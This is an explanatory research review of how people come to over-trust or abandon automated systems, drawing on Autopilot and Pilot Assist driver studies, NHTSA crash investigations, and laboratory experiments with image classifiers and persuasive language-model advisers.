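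The warning given in advance had the most practical promise. It didn't significantly lower trust at the start, and the drivers who received it showed no significant drop after the malfunction. However, there were only 12 such drivers, and the researchers tested each group's trust over time separately rather than comparing the two drops. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the practice malfunction. And trust that stays high after a failure is not necessarily well calibrated. Drivers with well-calibrated trust would trust the car less near white trucks and no less elsewhere, which a single overall rating can't show.

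The drives were short, and the drivers were mostly young and in no danger. One malfunction in 23 miles is also far more than any owner would tolerate. That high failure rate makes the experiment similar to an enriched test set, and the experiment can't show what happens to drivers over months without a failure.

### The same drivers over weeks and months

Drivers do learn about these systems from experience. In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (2022), the motoring charity AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety followed 39 people who had recently bought their first car with adaptive cruise control, and tested their knowledge of the system six times over six months. Average scores rose, mainly because drivers learned more about what the system can't do.

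The improvement came from drivers who already understood the system fairly well. Those with low scores didn't improve, and some got worse. One group of low scorers was also highly confident, and six months of driving didn't correct that. On average, the owners still knew less at the end than drivers who had received thorough training in an earlier study.

Drivers who know a system's limits may still stop watching the road. To study how drivers behave, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent volunteers cars fitted with cameras for a month. The first results, from ten drivers of a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, appeared in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). IIHS later corrected the figures after finding errors in how analysts had coded the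 video. In the corrected figures, drivers using Pilot Assist were 17 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel at the end of the month as at the start, and more than three times as likely to be disengaged in some way.

Behaviour can be quite rare even when the ratio is 17. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data from these ten drivers as group A and added two more groups, for 29 drivers and about 8,600 miles in all. Group A had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of the time with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the last two. The researchers also measured how often drivers did things that occupied their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

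| Group | Hours with Pilot Assist, first and second half | Distracted with Pilot Assist, first and second half | Distracted when driving manually, first and second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1.6 and 1.0 | 5.7% and 18.8% | 12.1% and 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 2.4 and 0.6 | 7.4% and 24.7% | 12.8% and 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 18.0 and 7.9 | 31.8% and 33.7% | 15.2% and 18.7% |

At first, groups A and B were more attentive with the system on than without it, but by the second half of the month they were less attentive with it on. This looks like growing over-trust, but it rests on very little driving time. Group B's 24.7% distraction figure represents about nine minutes in total across ten people. Drivers also used the automation less in the second half, and those who disliked it may have stopped using it, so that more of the data came from drivers who trusted it. Only two of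 the six comparisons between Pilot Assist and manual driving showed a statistically significant rise in overall distraction (group B in the second half and group C in the first).

Group C has much more data and shows no build-up. Its drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the beginning. They had newer software, and their training had emphasised the system's benefits. The researchers had also recruited them for the amount of motorway driving they did. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan and colleagues, 2025), suggests that a lot of driving on roads where the system does well may speed up the change in behaviour. That fits the idea that uneventful miles build trust, but the study can't separate this effect from the other differences between the groups.

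With adaptive cruise control alone, where drivers still had to steer, the changes over the month were smaller and went in both directions. Reagan and colleagues, however, describe a six-week study by McDonnell and colleagues in which drivers had a higher mental workload with partial automation than without it, even after practice. Their workload with the system fell over the six weeks only on the simpler of the motorways tested.

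None of these studies measured trust and attention together, so some of the distraction may come from boredom or hunger rather than trust.

### The Autopilot investigation

The largest body of crash evidence comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. It opened an investigation of Autopilot on 13 August 2021, after crashes at scenes where emergency workers were present. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports the findings from 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use.

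They set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully on, or there was too little information. Another 112 involved a test version of Tesla's more ambitious Full Self-Driving software or fell into a catch-all category. That left 467 crashes of three kinds. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 13 of these crashes were fatal. In 145, the car lost its grip, typically on a wet road. In the other 111, the driver had apparently turned the wheel and unknowingly switched off the automatic steering, while the cruise control stayed on.

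The frontal crashes are the best evidence of over-reliance. In 109 of them, investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 it was at least five seconds, enough time to travel over 500 feet at 70 miles per hour, and in 19 of those it was ten seconds or more. In 82% of 135 incidents with braking data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In July 2023, for example, a Model Y in Virginia drove into the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path, although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid it. The drivers in these crashes had met Autopilot's requirements for showing that they were engaged.

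The 111 accidental switch-offs are harder to classify. Those drivers seem to have believed that the car was steering when it wasn't, which is a different mistake from overestimating how well the system works. In 43 of the 55 cases studied more closely, the car crashed within five seconds of the steering switching off. An inattentive driver would have had more trouble noticing the change, so over-trust may have contributed, but the crash records aren't enough to determine how much.

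NHTSA also blamed the design. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its own steering off, which may have discouraged them from taking part in the driving. The agency also argued that the name "Autopilot" could lead people to expect too much, whereas competitors preferred words like "assist". The name is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist also got distracted.

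In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars, nearly all of its cars on US roads, according to Quartz. One of the remedy's five parts was an option to turn Autopilot on with a single pull of the lever, after which an accidental steering override would also switch off cruise control. Another part, described in Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened*, suspended automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

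NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, citing a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. At the same time, it opened a query into whether the recall had fixed the problem, listing 20 crashes. The crashes were good reason to investigate, but without knowing how many miles the updated cars had driven, nobody could tell from them whether the recall had partly worked or failed.

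The agency has since turned to Full Self-Driving, which also requires supervision. In October 2025 it began examining manoeuvres in which the software breaks traffic laws, according to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026). In March 2026 it moved a probe of Full Self-Driving to an "engineering analysis", which typically precedes a recall, and expanded it to about 3.2 million vehicles. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* lists crashes, poor visibility and the adequacy of driver warnings among the regulator's concerns with Tesla's driver assistance. Investigators have not resolved these questions, so they are not findings of over-trust.

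### Misuse, over-trust and the missing miles

Tesla accepted the recall but described the problem differently. In its filing, as quoted by NHTSA, it conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". In Tesla's account, the driver knows the rules and breaks them, and the car should have done more to stop her. NHTSA agrees that drivers misused Autopilot but calls the misuse foreseeable and attributes it to mistaken expectations. The same crash fits both descriptions because data recorders store braking and steering but not what the driver believed.

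Tesla also publishes crash rates for driving with and without Autopilot, usually as miles driven per crash in which an airbag or similar device went off. NHTSA found that only 18% of crashes reported to police involve an airbag going off, so the measure leaves out most crashes. Tesla may also not hear about a severe crash if the car has no mobile signal or the impact breaks its antenna. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of crash reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the crash, although the rules generally require them within one to five days.

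Even complete crash counts can mislead if assisted and unassisted miles are driven on different roads. Suppose motorways have one crash per million miles and other roads have three. If drivers use a system on every motorway mile and nowhere else, assisted driving will have a third of the crash rate of unassisted driving even if the system has no effect. Comparing manufacturers is also difficult because most of Tesla's competitors learn of crashes mainly from customers' claims and may miss more of them than Tesla does. NHTSA therefore relied on the circumstances of each crash as well as the number of reports.

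NHTSA's analysis has no comparison group of unassisted drivers, who also run into things they should have seen. And when an attentive driver catches a failure in time, there is no crash to report. So the records establish that Autopilot's safeguards let some drivers stop watching the road, with fatal results, but they can't show what share of Autopilot users over-trust it or whether those who crashed would have paid more attention without it.

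In July 2024 IIHS reported little evidence from crash and insurance records that the systems prevent crashes overall, which makes this uncertainty harder to accept. The clearest data came from BMW and Nissan cars. The institute's president compared partial automation to conveniences such as power windows or heated seats.

### Reminding drivers to watch the road

Cars can try to keep drivers alert during uneventful miles by monitoring them. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how 14 people new to partial automation responded to Autopilot's reminders during a month with a Tesla Model 3. At the time, Autopilot checked for attention by sensing small turns of the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a message and a flashing light, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of automatic steering for the rest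 of the trip.

The volunteers drove a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. The rate of first reminders rose by 26% between the first and fourth weeks, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64% (IIHS, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, 2024). Drivers responded faster, but they also looked away more and took both hands off the wheel more often around the reminders. One driver caused 12 of the 16 lockouts.

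The drivers had learned the timing of the reminders because they had thousands of chances to see what registered on the steering sensor. They had almost no chance to learn what happens when the system fails and nobody is watching the road. At the hypothetical rate of one critical failure per 10,000 miles, all 14 drivers together would have met about one failure that month. The sensor was also a poor measure of attention. In about half of the alerts, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough.

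Cameras that follow the driver's eyes measure something closer to attention. The cars in the study had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it for monitoring. Better monitoring might make drivers more confident as well as more attentive. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports a survey of people who used Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist or Tesla's Autopilot. Super Cruise monitors drivers with such a camera and allows hands-free driving. Its users were the most likely to think that doing other things while driving was safer with the system on, followed by Autopilot users and then ProPILOT Assist users. The owners chose their cars, so the survey can't show whether the difference comes from the camera, the hands-free driving or the kind of people who buy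 each car.

A simpler option is to let the driver keep steering a little. Volvo told Reagan and colleagues that, to keep drivers involved, its updates allowed more manual steering before lane centring became inactive. Another survey, IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, found that owners of cars with shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. These are stated intentions, and people don't always know how they will react. To check them, a manufacturer could record where the driver was looking each time she or the car had to correct a mistake, including the many times when the car hit nothing.

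## Experiments on the order of errors and on feedback

In a laboratory, experimenters can choose when a system makes its errors and whether participants find out about them, so they can compare how people respond to errors they know about and errors they don't. In real use, nobody can rerun a driver's first month with the same failures in a different week, or tell her after each trip which of the car's mistakes she missed.

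### Forty insects in two orders

*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) tested whether early errors damage trust more than late ones. The study recruited 116 people and analysed the results of 111. About half had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, the study of insects. The rest, mostly computing students, knew little or nothing about it.

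Everyone reviewed the same 40 photographs of insects and spiders. Each had a name written by an entomologist on the research team but presented as the output of an image classifier. Nineteen names were right and 21 were wrong, so the imaginary classifier was 47.5% accurate. Each photograph also had a *saliency map*, a coloured overlay on the parts of the image that supposedly led to the classification.

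Within each group, about half the participants saw all the correct names first, and the rest saw all the wrong names first. After every five images they rated their trust from 1 to 7, which gave eight ratings over a session of about 20 minutes. At the end they estimated the classifier's accuracy and completed a longer questionnaire about trust.

The novices trusted the classifier and overestimated its accuracy whether they saw the correct or the wrong names first. Trained participants who saw the wrong names first had much lower average trust than any other group. The trained participants who saw the correct names first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared, and 21 of the 28 described this fall in their closing comments. Of the 27 who saw the wrong names first, only eight said their trust had risen. Eleven said they had never trusted the system, and five said their trust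 had fallen, although the names were getting better.

Part of the difference in average trust is arithmetic. It would appear even if participants were perfectly calibrated and reported the share of correct names so far each time the researchers asked about trust.

| Images seen | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct names first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 76% | 63% | 54% | 47.5% |
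| Wrong names first | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 30% | 40% | 47.5% |

Her eight answers would average about 80% in one order and 17% in the other, even if first impressions had no lasting effect. It is fairer to compare participants at the end, when they had all seen the same 40 images. Trained participants who had seen the correct names first still gave higher estimates of accuracy. In the final trust questionnaire, the effect of order fell just short of statistical significance, and there was no reliable sign that it differed between trained participants and novices. First impressions probably did have a lasting effect, but a smaller one than the average ratings suggest.

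The calibrated participant would also gain almost as much trust when the errors came first as she would lose when they came last. The real trained participants lost a lot when the errors came last but gained only a little when they came first. This fits the common finding that trust is easier to lose than to regain, but the published test doesn't establish that the loss was larger than the gain. It compared a fall with a rise, so its result could have been significant even if the two were equally large.

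### Recognising an error

An error can lower a user's trust only if the user recognises it. Nourani and colleagues describe no step in which they told participants whether a name was right, so the trained participants had to judge this from their own knowledge. One photograph showed a metalmark butterfly with the label "Brown argus butterfly". An entomologist might reject that label at once, but a computing student would have no obvious reason to doubt it. The novices therefore probably experienced the two orders of errors in much the same way.

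Two details of the design may have made the novices even more trusting. The entomologist had drawn the saliency maps herself, marking the parts she would use to identify each animal, so even the wrong names came with an expert's highlights. A real classifier that mistook one butterfly for another might have highlighted a leaf. The instructions also advised participants to consult the map when they didn't recognise the animal. A further limitation is that the researchers couldn't randomly assign expertise, and computing students may differ from entomologists in their attitude to AI as well as in their knowledge of insects.

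Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, found a similar lack of learning among people without expert knowledge. They showed 15 AI assessments of skin lesions to 418 adults in the UK, without telling them which assessments were correct. Each assessment included a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map. Participants' trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, although the researchers had predicted that it would. Only one of the introductions given before the cases reliably affected calibration, and only for ratings of individual cases. It told some participants that rotating or blurring a photograph could change the assessment a great deal.

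The particular set of 15 cases affected calibration more than the introduction did. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the gap between a person's trust and the system's performance on that person's cases. If performance differs between sets, the gap will differ too, even if nobody's trust changes. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that participants noticed how well the AI was doing.

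### Five conversations with an assistant

Neither experiment varied feedback, so neither could show that it would have helped. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether feedback helps in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The researchers had chosen questions that people often get wrong, and the 123 students in the first experiment scored 49%, about the same as guessing.

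Each student then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", which was really OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The researchers had told it to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The conversations could last up to five minutes but averaged just over one. In the first four, the advisor argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. It agreed with the student's original answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in two, so she couldn't judge its accuracy by how often it agreed with her. After each conversation she answered the question again. In the first experiment, the screen then showed her the correct answer.

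In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the student. The researchers recorded whether the student switched to its answer and how much her confidence changed. The table shows the share of students who switched, grouped by the assistant's record in the first four conversations.

| Experiment | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
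| 2: no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: AI adviser, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human adviser, feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, the difference between the always-right and always-wrong assistants is statistically significant. The smaller differences, between 95% and 80% and between 80% and 61%, are not significant. However, students' confidence moved significantly further towards the always-right assistant's answer than towards the half-right assistant's.

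After four proven errors by the assistant, 61% of students still followed it on the fifth question. Each student had been very unsure about that question, with an average confidence of 21%, so some might have changed their answers anyway. Jones and colleagues put the chance of this at half the difference between 100% and the student's confidence, which gives an average of 40%. The 61% exceeds that baseline by 21 percentage points, still more than chance would explain.

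The second experiment had no feedback, and the assistant's record made no difference. This result has two weaknesses: nearly everyone switched, which left little room for a difference to appear, and the researchers ran the experiment at a different time and with different students than the first. The third experiment dealt with both problems. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. For the fifth conversation, they chose the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer against a student who felt sure of the right one.

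With feedback, 67% followed the assistant that had always been right and 21% followed the one that had always been wrong, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With about 50 people in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference without feedback runs from a 10-point advantage for the assistant with the good record to a 30-point advantage for the one with the bad record. The results are therefore compatible with a small benefit from a good record, and they don't show that people without feedback prefer bad assistants. They do rule out a benefit close to the 46-point gap that appeared with feedback.

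In about 8% of the third experiment's conversations, the assistant went against its instructions and conceded the point to the student. Students rarely adopted an answer the assistant had abandoned, so it would probably have persuaded somewhat more of them if it had followed its instructions more consistently.

### A good record and then a wrong answer

Feedback made students rely more on an assistant with a good record and less on one with a bad record, but it didn't always protect them from wrong answers. In the third experiment, every student who switched gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Among students whose assistant had been right four times, 67% switched with feedback and 38% without it. Jones and colleagues report no separate test of this difference, but with groups of this size it is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Among students whose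 assistant had a bad record, feedback reduced switching from 48% to 21%.

Four correct answers are a very short record. By the calculation used earlier for clean records, they are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an error rate of up to 53%. But the feedback also showed the students that their own certainty was a poor guide, because they had answered two of the first four questions wrongly with great confidence. The assistant had been right each time, so deferring to it was reasonable, even though switching counts as over-reliance.

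Some students in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a message naming one answer as correct. Far fewer people followed these hints than followed advice given in conversation, but the source's record had a similar effect. With feedback, 25% followed hints from a source that had always been right and 6% followed hints from one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. A source's record seems to affect whether people follow it even without any rapport, provided they know how often it has been right.

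Reliance was high from the start. In the fourth experiment, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation, before it had any track record, ended up accepting its answer. Reliance fell when feedback exposed errors. In the first experiment, it dropped from 77% to 54% over four conversations with the assistant that was right half the time, counting only conversations in which the assistant and the student disagreed. Without feedback, in the second experiment, reliance did not change systematically in any group.

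It is harder to say whether a good record increased reliance. In the fourth experiment, the researchers' planned comparison showed a rise from 83% to 90%, which could be due to chance. But the AI had argued for the truth more often in the first conversations than in the last, which made the starting figure too high. The researchers later added a fairer comparison, which showed a rise from 74% to 90% and was just statistically significant. So trust may have grown a little, as it did among Kraus and colleagues' drivers, but most of it was there before the first conversation.

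### Doubts that people did not act on

Even without feedback, students noticed some errors. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, which covered questions they felt sure about, 83% accepted the always-right assistant's answer when it disagreed with them, compared with 53% for the always-wrong one. They also rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often. Yet in the fifth conversation they followed both assistants equally, so resisting individual claims had not made them warier of the assistant that made them.

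Even with feedback, people's behaviour didn't fully match their opinion of the assistant. Students in the first experiment rated the always-wrong assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had just accepted its last answer. This fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance, since a person may think badly of an adviser and still prefer its answer to her own guess.

Jones and colleagues pooled the four experiments and found that true claims persuaded people more often than false ones only when people were confident in their original answer. True claims had an estimated advantage of about one percentage point at 50% confidence and about 17 points at 90%. Novices and trained participants differed in a similar way in the insect experiment, since people who know something about a question have a way to spot a false answer.

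However, confidence is a poor substitute for knowledge, as 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade about it, whereas entomology courses made a large difference to Nourani and colleagues' participants. These results may not conflict, because only 3% of the self-ratings were at the advanced level, and a year or more of university courses is a better measure of knowledge than a self-rating.

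### Human advisers

The participants in the fourth experiment were US adults recruited online, and some of them acted as advisers to others. The AI advisers used GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, and everyone who got advice also got feedback. The researchers didn't tell people whether their adviser was human, but 94% of those who talked to the AI recognised that it was an AI.

Across all conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed from the start, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. A perfect record also made much more difference for AI advisers than for human ones. In the final conversation, 90% of people followed an AI that had always been right, and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference between the AI's 35-point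 gap and the humans' six-point gap is statistically significant.

These human advisers were other participants, not experts. They had to argue against their own original answer about half the time, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A listener who learns that such an adviser was right may think it was luck. The experiment therefore compares a fluent AI with strangers who knew little about the questions. People might give a good doctor or engineer more credit for their track record.

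### When errors come and how bad they are

The insect experiment suggests that early errors damage trust the most, but other experiments suggest that late ones do. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to play the part of a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting children on social media. Each saw an AI classify 14 images. For most participants, the AI made a single mistake, flagging something harmless as dangerous, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. The mistake was either severe or minor, as rated by an earlier group. Participants rated their trust once, from 1 to 5, after the last image.

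Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error did. When the two settings were analyzed separately, only the military one showed significant differences between individual conditions. In that setting, a severe error at the end lowered trust by about 0.85 points compared with no error. However, the published list of significant differences doesn't include one between severe late errors and severe early ones, and the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant when the researchers left out the groups that saw no error. There is fairly good evidence that severe errors hurt trust, especially when they have just happened, but weaker evidence that the same severe error hurts more at the end than at the beginning.

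This can be reconciled with the insect experiment. Freel and colleagues' participants who saw an early error then saw 13 correct classifications before anyone asked about their trust. Some wrote that they had started with a bad impression and changed their minds, much as Kraus and colleagues' drivers regained trust after one malfunction. Nourani and colleagues' trained participants saw 21 errors in a row before the first correct name. Trust can recover after a single early mistake, but a long run of mistakes may fix people's opinion of the system. Freel and colleagues' participants who saw an error on the last image had no time to regain trust before they were asked about it, and nobody asked them again a day later.

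How confidently a system presents a wrong answer also matters. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied this with a betting game of 60 rounds. In each round, participants saw a question, an answer from a simulated AI and a score for its confidence. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned the truth. The questions were about invented facts, so participants could judge the answers only by the score. Normally the AI was right 70% of the time and gave higher scores to its correct answers.

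After ten normal rounds, one group saw five wrong answers with confidence scores between 70% and 100%, and then 45 more normal rounds. They bet an average of 5 cents, while a group that saw only normal rounds bet 7 cents. Five correct answers with low scores had a smaller effect. In the last 20 rounds, the group that had seen the confident errors judged 90% of answers correctly, close to the other group's 92%, but still bet only 5.3 cents a round, compared with 6.8. These participants had relearned how to read the score but were losing money by not acting on it.

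Dhuliawala and colleagues use the bet as a measure of trust in the AI, but it more precisely measures participants' confidence in their own ability to tell when the AI was right, since they could also bet that it was wrong. A user of a system that reports its confidence mainly needs this ability. In another version of the game, with trivia and maths questions, confident errors in one subject lowered bets in both, though more in the subject where they occurred. In Lee and See's terms, participants' trust had only limited functional specificity.

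### When people abandon a system that errs

People also reject systems that would have served them well. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people avoid an algorithm and favour humans after seeing it make an error, according to a summary by Nourani and colleagues. Dietvorst and his co-authors named this *algorithm aversion* and called it erroneous in their title. Jones and colleagues contrast it with *algorithm appreciation*, a term from Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), for circumstances in which people trust computers too much.

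The experiments in this section suggest that people become averse to a system only if they know about its errors. The trained participants in Nourani and colleagues' experiment recognised the errors, and those who saw the errors first said they didn't want to use the system in future. Dhuliawala and colleagues' participants learned about every error from the screen, and bet too cautiously for the rest of the game. The novices in the insect experiment and the students without feedback showed little sign of aversion, even though their systems were wrong at least half the time.

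It makes sense that people tolerate a bad adviser longer when they have no better source. With feedback, 61% of students followed the always-wrong assistant when their own answer was close to a guess, compared with 21% when they felt sure of it. However, the two experiments also differed in other ways, including the chance of switching without any advice.

The fourth experiment allows a partial comparison between errors by machines and by humans. Known errors reduced the AI's influence much more than that of human advisers, as algorithm aversion would predict. But the AI started with more influence, and after two errors in four conversations it still persuaded about as many people as a human with a perfect record (55% against 51%). Participants didn't have to choose between a human and an AI, so the experiment doesn't test algorithm aversion directly, but it does show that people can lose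 trust in a machine faster than in a person and still trust it a good deal.

### Too many errors in too little time

In all these experiments, people saw far more errors than most would in ordinary use of a system good enough to release. The insect classifier was wrong more than half the time, and Jones and colleagues' bad assistants were wrong half the time or always. Even the normal rounds of the betting game had a 30% error rate, the same as the suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment. Freel and colleagues' experiment came closest to everyday use, with either one error in 14 images or none.

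The reason is the same as for enriched test sets. The imaginary system from the start of this report gets 2.95% of requests wrong, so about 30% of participants would get no errors in 40 uses, and a researcher can't study how people react to errors they never see. The chance of four errors in four uses would be less than one in a million. For a user who makes only hard requests, which the system gets wrong 40% of the time, it would be about one in 39. An assistant that is always wrong is therefore an extreme case, but a few people who ask only the kinds of questions a system handles badly would have a similar experience.

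The experiments were also short. The insect task took about 20 minutes, the 14 images about 14 minutes and the betting game less than seven. Participants couldn't stop using the system. In ordinary life, an entomologist would probably have given up on it long before the first correct name, which came after 21 wrong ones. Some participants had little reason to try hard, because Jones and colleagues paid nothing for correct answers, but the betting game and the skin-lesion study did reward accuracy.

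These objections weaken the finding about feedback the least. If people don't become warier of an assistant that is wrong every time, they are unlikely to do so when it is wrong three times in a hundred. Rarity could even make matters worse, if people overlook rare errors as screeners overlook rare weapons in luggage. Longer use may still help, because over several months people may discover an error when a bill arrives, a repair fails or a friend disagrees. Jones and colleagues gave people either immediate, authoritative feedback or none, and most real feedback is somewhere in between.

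High initial reliance doesn't depend on the error rate, because Jones and colleagues measured it before participants had a track record to judge. It may depend on the kind of question, since people probably give up an answer about billiard balls more easily than one about politics or their own family.

How far trust falls after an error is much less certain. In the betting game, one confident error reduced later bets by about half a cent, which could be chance, whereas five reduced them by 1.4 cents. These results are not enough to predict how a user would react to one error after several hundred good answers. The effects of order are even harder to apply to real use, where errors rarely come in one block at the beginning or the end.

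The condition most like everyday use is the one in which the assistant was right four times and then wrong. An error rate of one in five is still high, but the assistant's record is clean until the mistake. Two thirds of the students who knew about that record gave up a correct answer. A longer experiment could put 40 or 400 correct answers before the mistake. Reliance might rise further, or people might learn in that time which kinds of question to check for themselves.

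## How people judge a language model from a few answers

To learn which questions to check, a user has to generalise from the answers she has seen to questions she hasn't asked yet. People judge each other this way too. Someone who watches a new colleague solve a tricky tax problem will probably trust him with an easier one. This is risky with language models, which can do well on one task and badly on another that looks similar or easier. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which GPT-4 improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the uneven boundary between these two groups of tasks a "jagged technological frontier".

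In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from questions they have seen a model answer to questions they haven't. Their *human generalization function* takes one question and the model's answer to it, and gives the probability a person assigns to the model answering a second question correctly. This probability is trust in the sense used so far.

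### Two averages

These beliefs affect which questions people give to a model. A benchmark has a fixed set of questions. If *p(x)* is the share of the benchmark that question *x* makes up, and *t(x)* is 1 when the model answers it correctly and 0 when it doesn't, then:

benchmark score = sum over all questions of *p(x)* × *t(x)*

In use, people choose the questions, partly according to what they think the model can do. If *h(x|f)* is the share that question *x* makes up of everything people ask model *f*, then:

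performance in use = sum over all questions of *h(x|f)* × *t(x)*

The *f* in *h(x|f)* matters because the shares of easy and hard questions can differ from one model to another. A tester who knows how often people ask each kind can reweight a balanced test to match. But she would need different weights for each model, and she couldn't measure them until people had started using that model.

A model that gets everything right that another does, and more, can't score lower on any fixed set of questions, but it can do worse in use. In Vafa and colleagues' example, both models answer all arithmetic questions correctly. Model A gets everything else wrong. Model B also gets multivariable calculus right, but not single-variable calculus, which most people would consider easier.

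For example, a user might have 100 questions, of which 50 are arithmetic, 40 are single-variable calculus and 10 are multivariable calculus. After a few tries with each of two models, she correctly concludes that model A can only do arithmetic, but she concludes that model B can do all of mathematics because she saw it solve a multivariable calculus problem.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
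| Benchmark with a third of each kind | 33% | 67% |
| Benchmark with her own mix of questions | 50% | 60% |
| Questions she hands over | 50 | 100 |
| Right answers | 50 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 40 |
| Performance in use | 100% | 60% |

Model B scores higher on both benchmarks, including the one that matches her needs exactly, but performs worse in use. Performance in use overstates how much model A helps her, though, because it leaves out the 50 calculus questions she had to answer herself. Model B gave her ten more right answers and 40 wrong ones. She would be better off with B if she could spot and discard the wrong answers without effort, but with A if each wrong answer does more than a quarter as much harm as a right one does good.

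Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal can happen with any pair of models like this unless the better one is never wrong or the weaker one is never right. Their proof relies on imagined people who ask the better model only a question it gets wrong, so it doesn't establish how often reversals happen, which depends on how people actually generalise.

### Nearly 19,000 judgements

The researchers surveyed people online, using 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two well-known benchmarks. One covers school, university and professional subjects, and the other contains puzzles meant to be hard for language models. Each respondent estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and then estimated its chances on the first question again. Each person did this for 15 pairs of questions.

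In a pilot with random pairs, most people's second estimate was the same as their first. This is usually reasonable, because a right answer about a television sitcom is little evidence of whether a model can do arithmetic. But it made random pairs an inefficient way to study changes of belief. So after each of seven survey rounds, the researchers trained a program to find pairs likely to change people's minds, and asked about those more often. They collected 18,972 judgements, including those on 492 pairs set aside for testing, each judged by at least eight people.

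Vafa and colleagues also needed to estimate what people would believe about pairs of questions nobody had judged, so that they could compare models on any pair. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict whether seeing one answer would change a person's estimate for another question. Its area under the curve was 0.81, where 0.5 is chance, which shows that people's generalisations follow patterns a program can learn. A simple formula that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60, and adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69.

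However, BERT would probably score below 0.81 on pairs taken at random. The researchers drew two thirds of the test pairs from the 1% that their program rated most likely to change beliefs, and one third from the 1% it rated least likely. This is another enriched test set, made up of the pairs that are easiest to tell apart.

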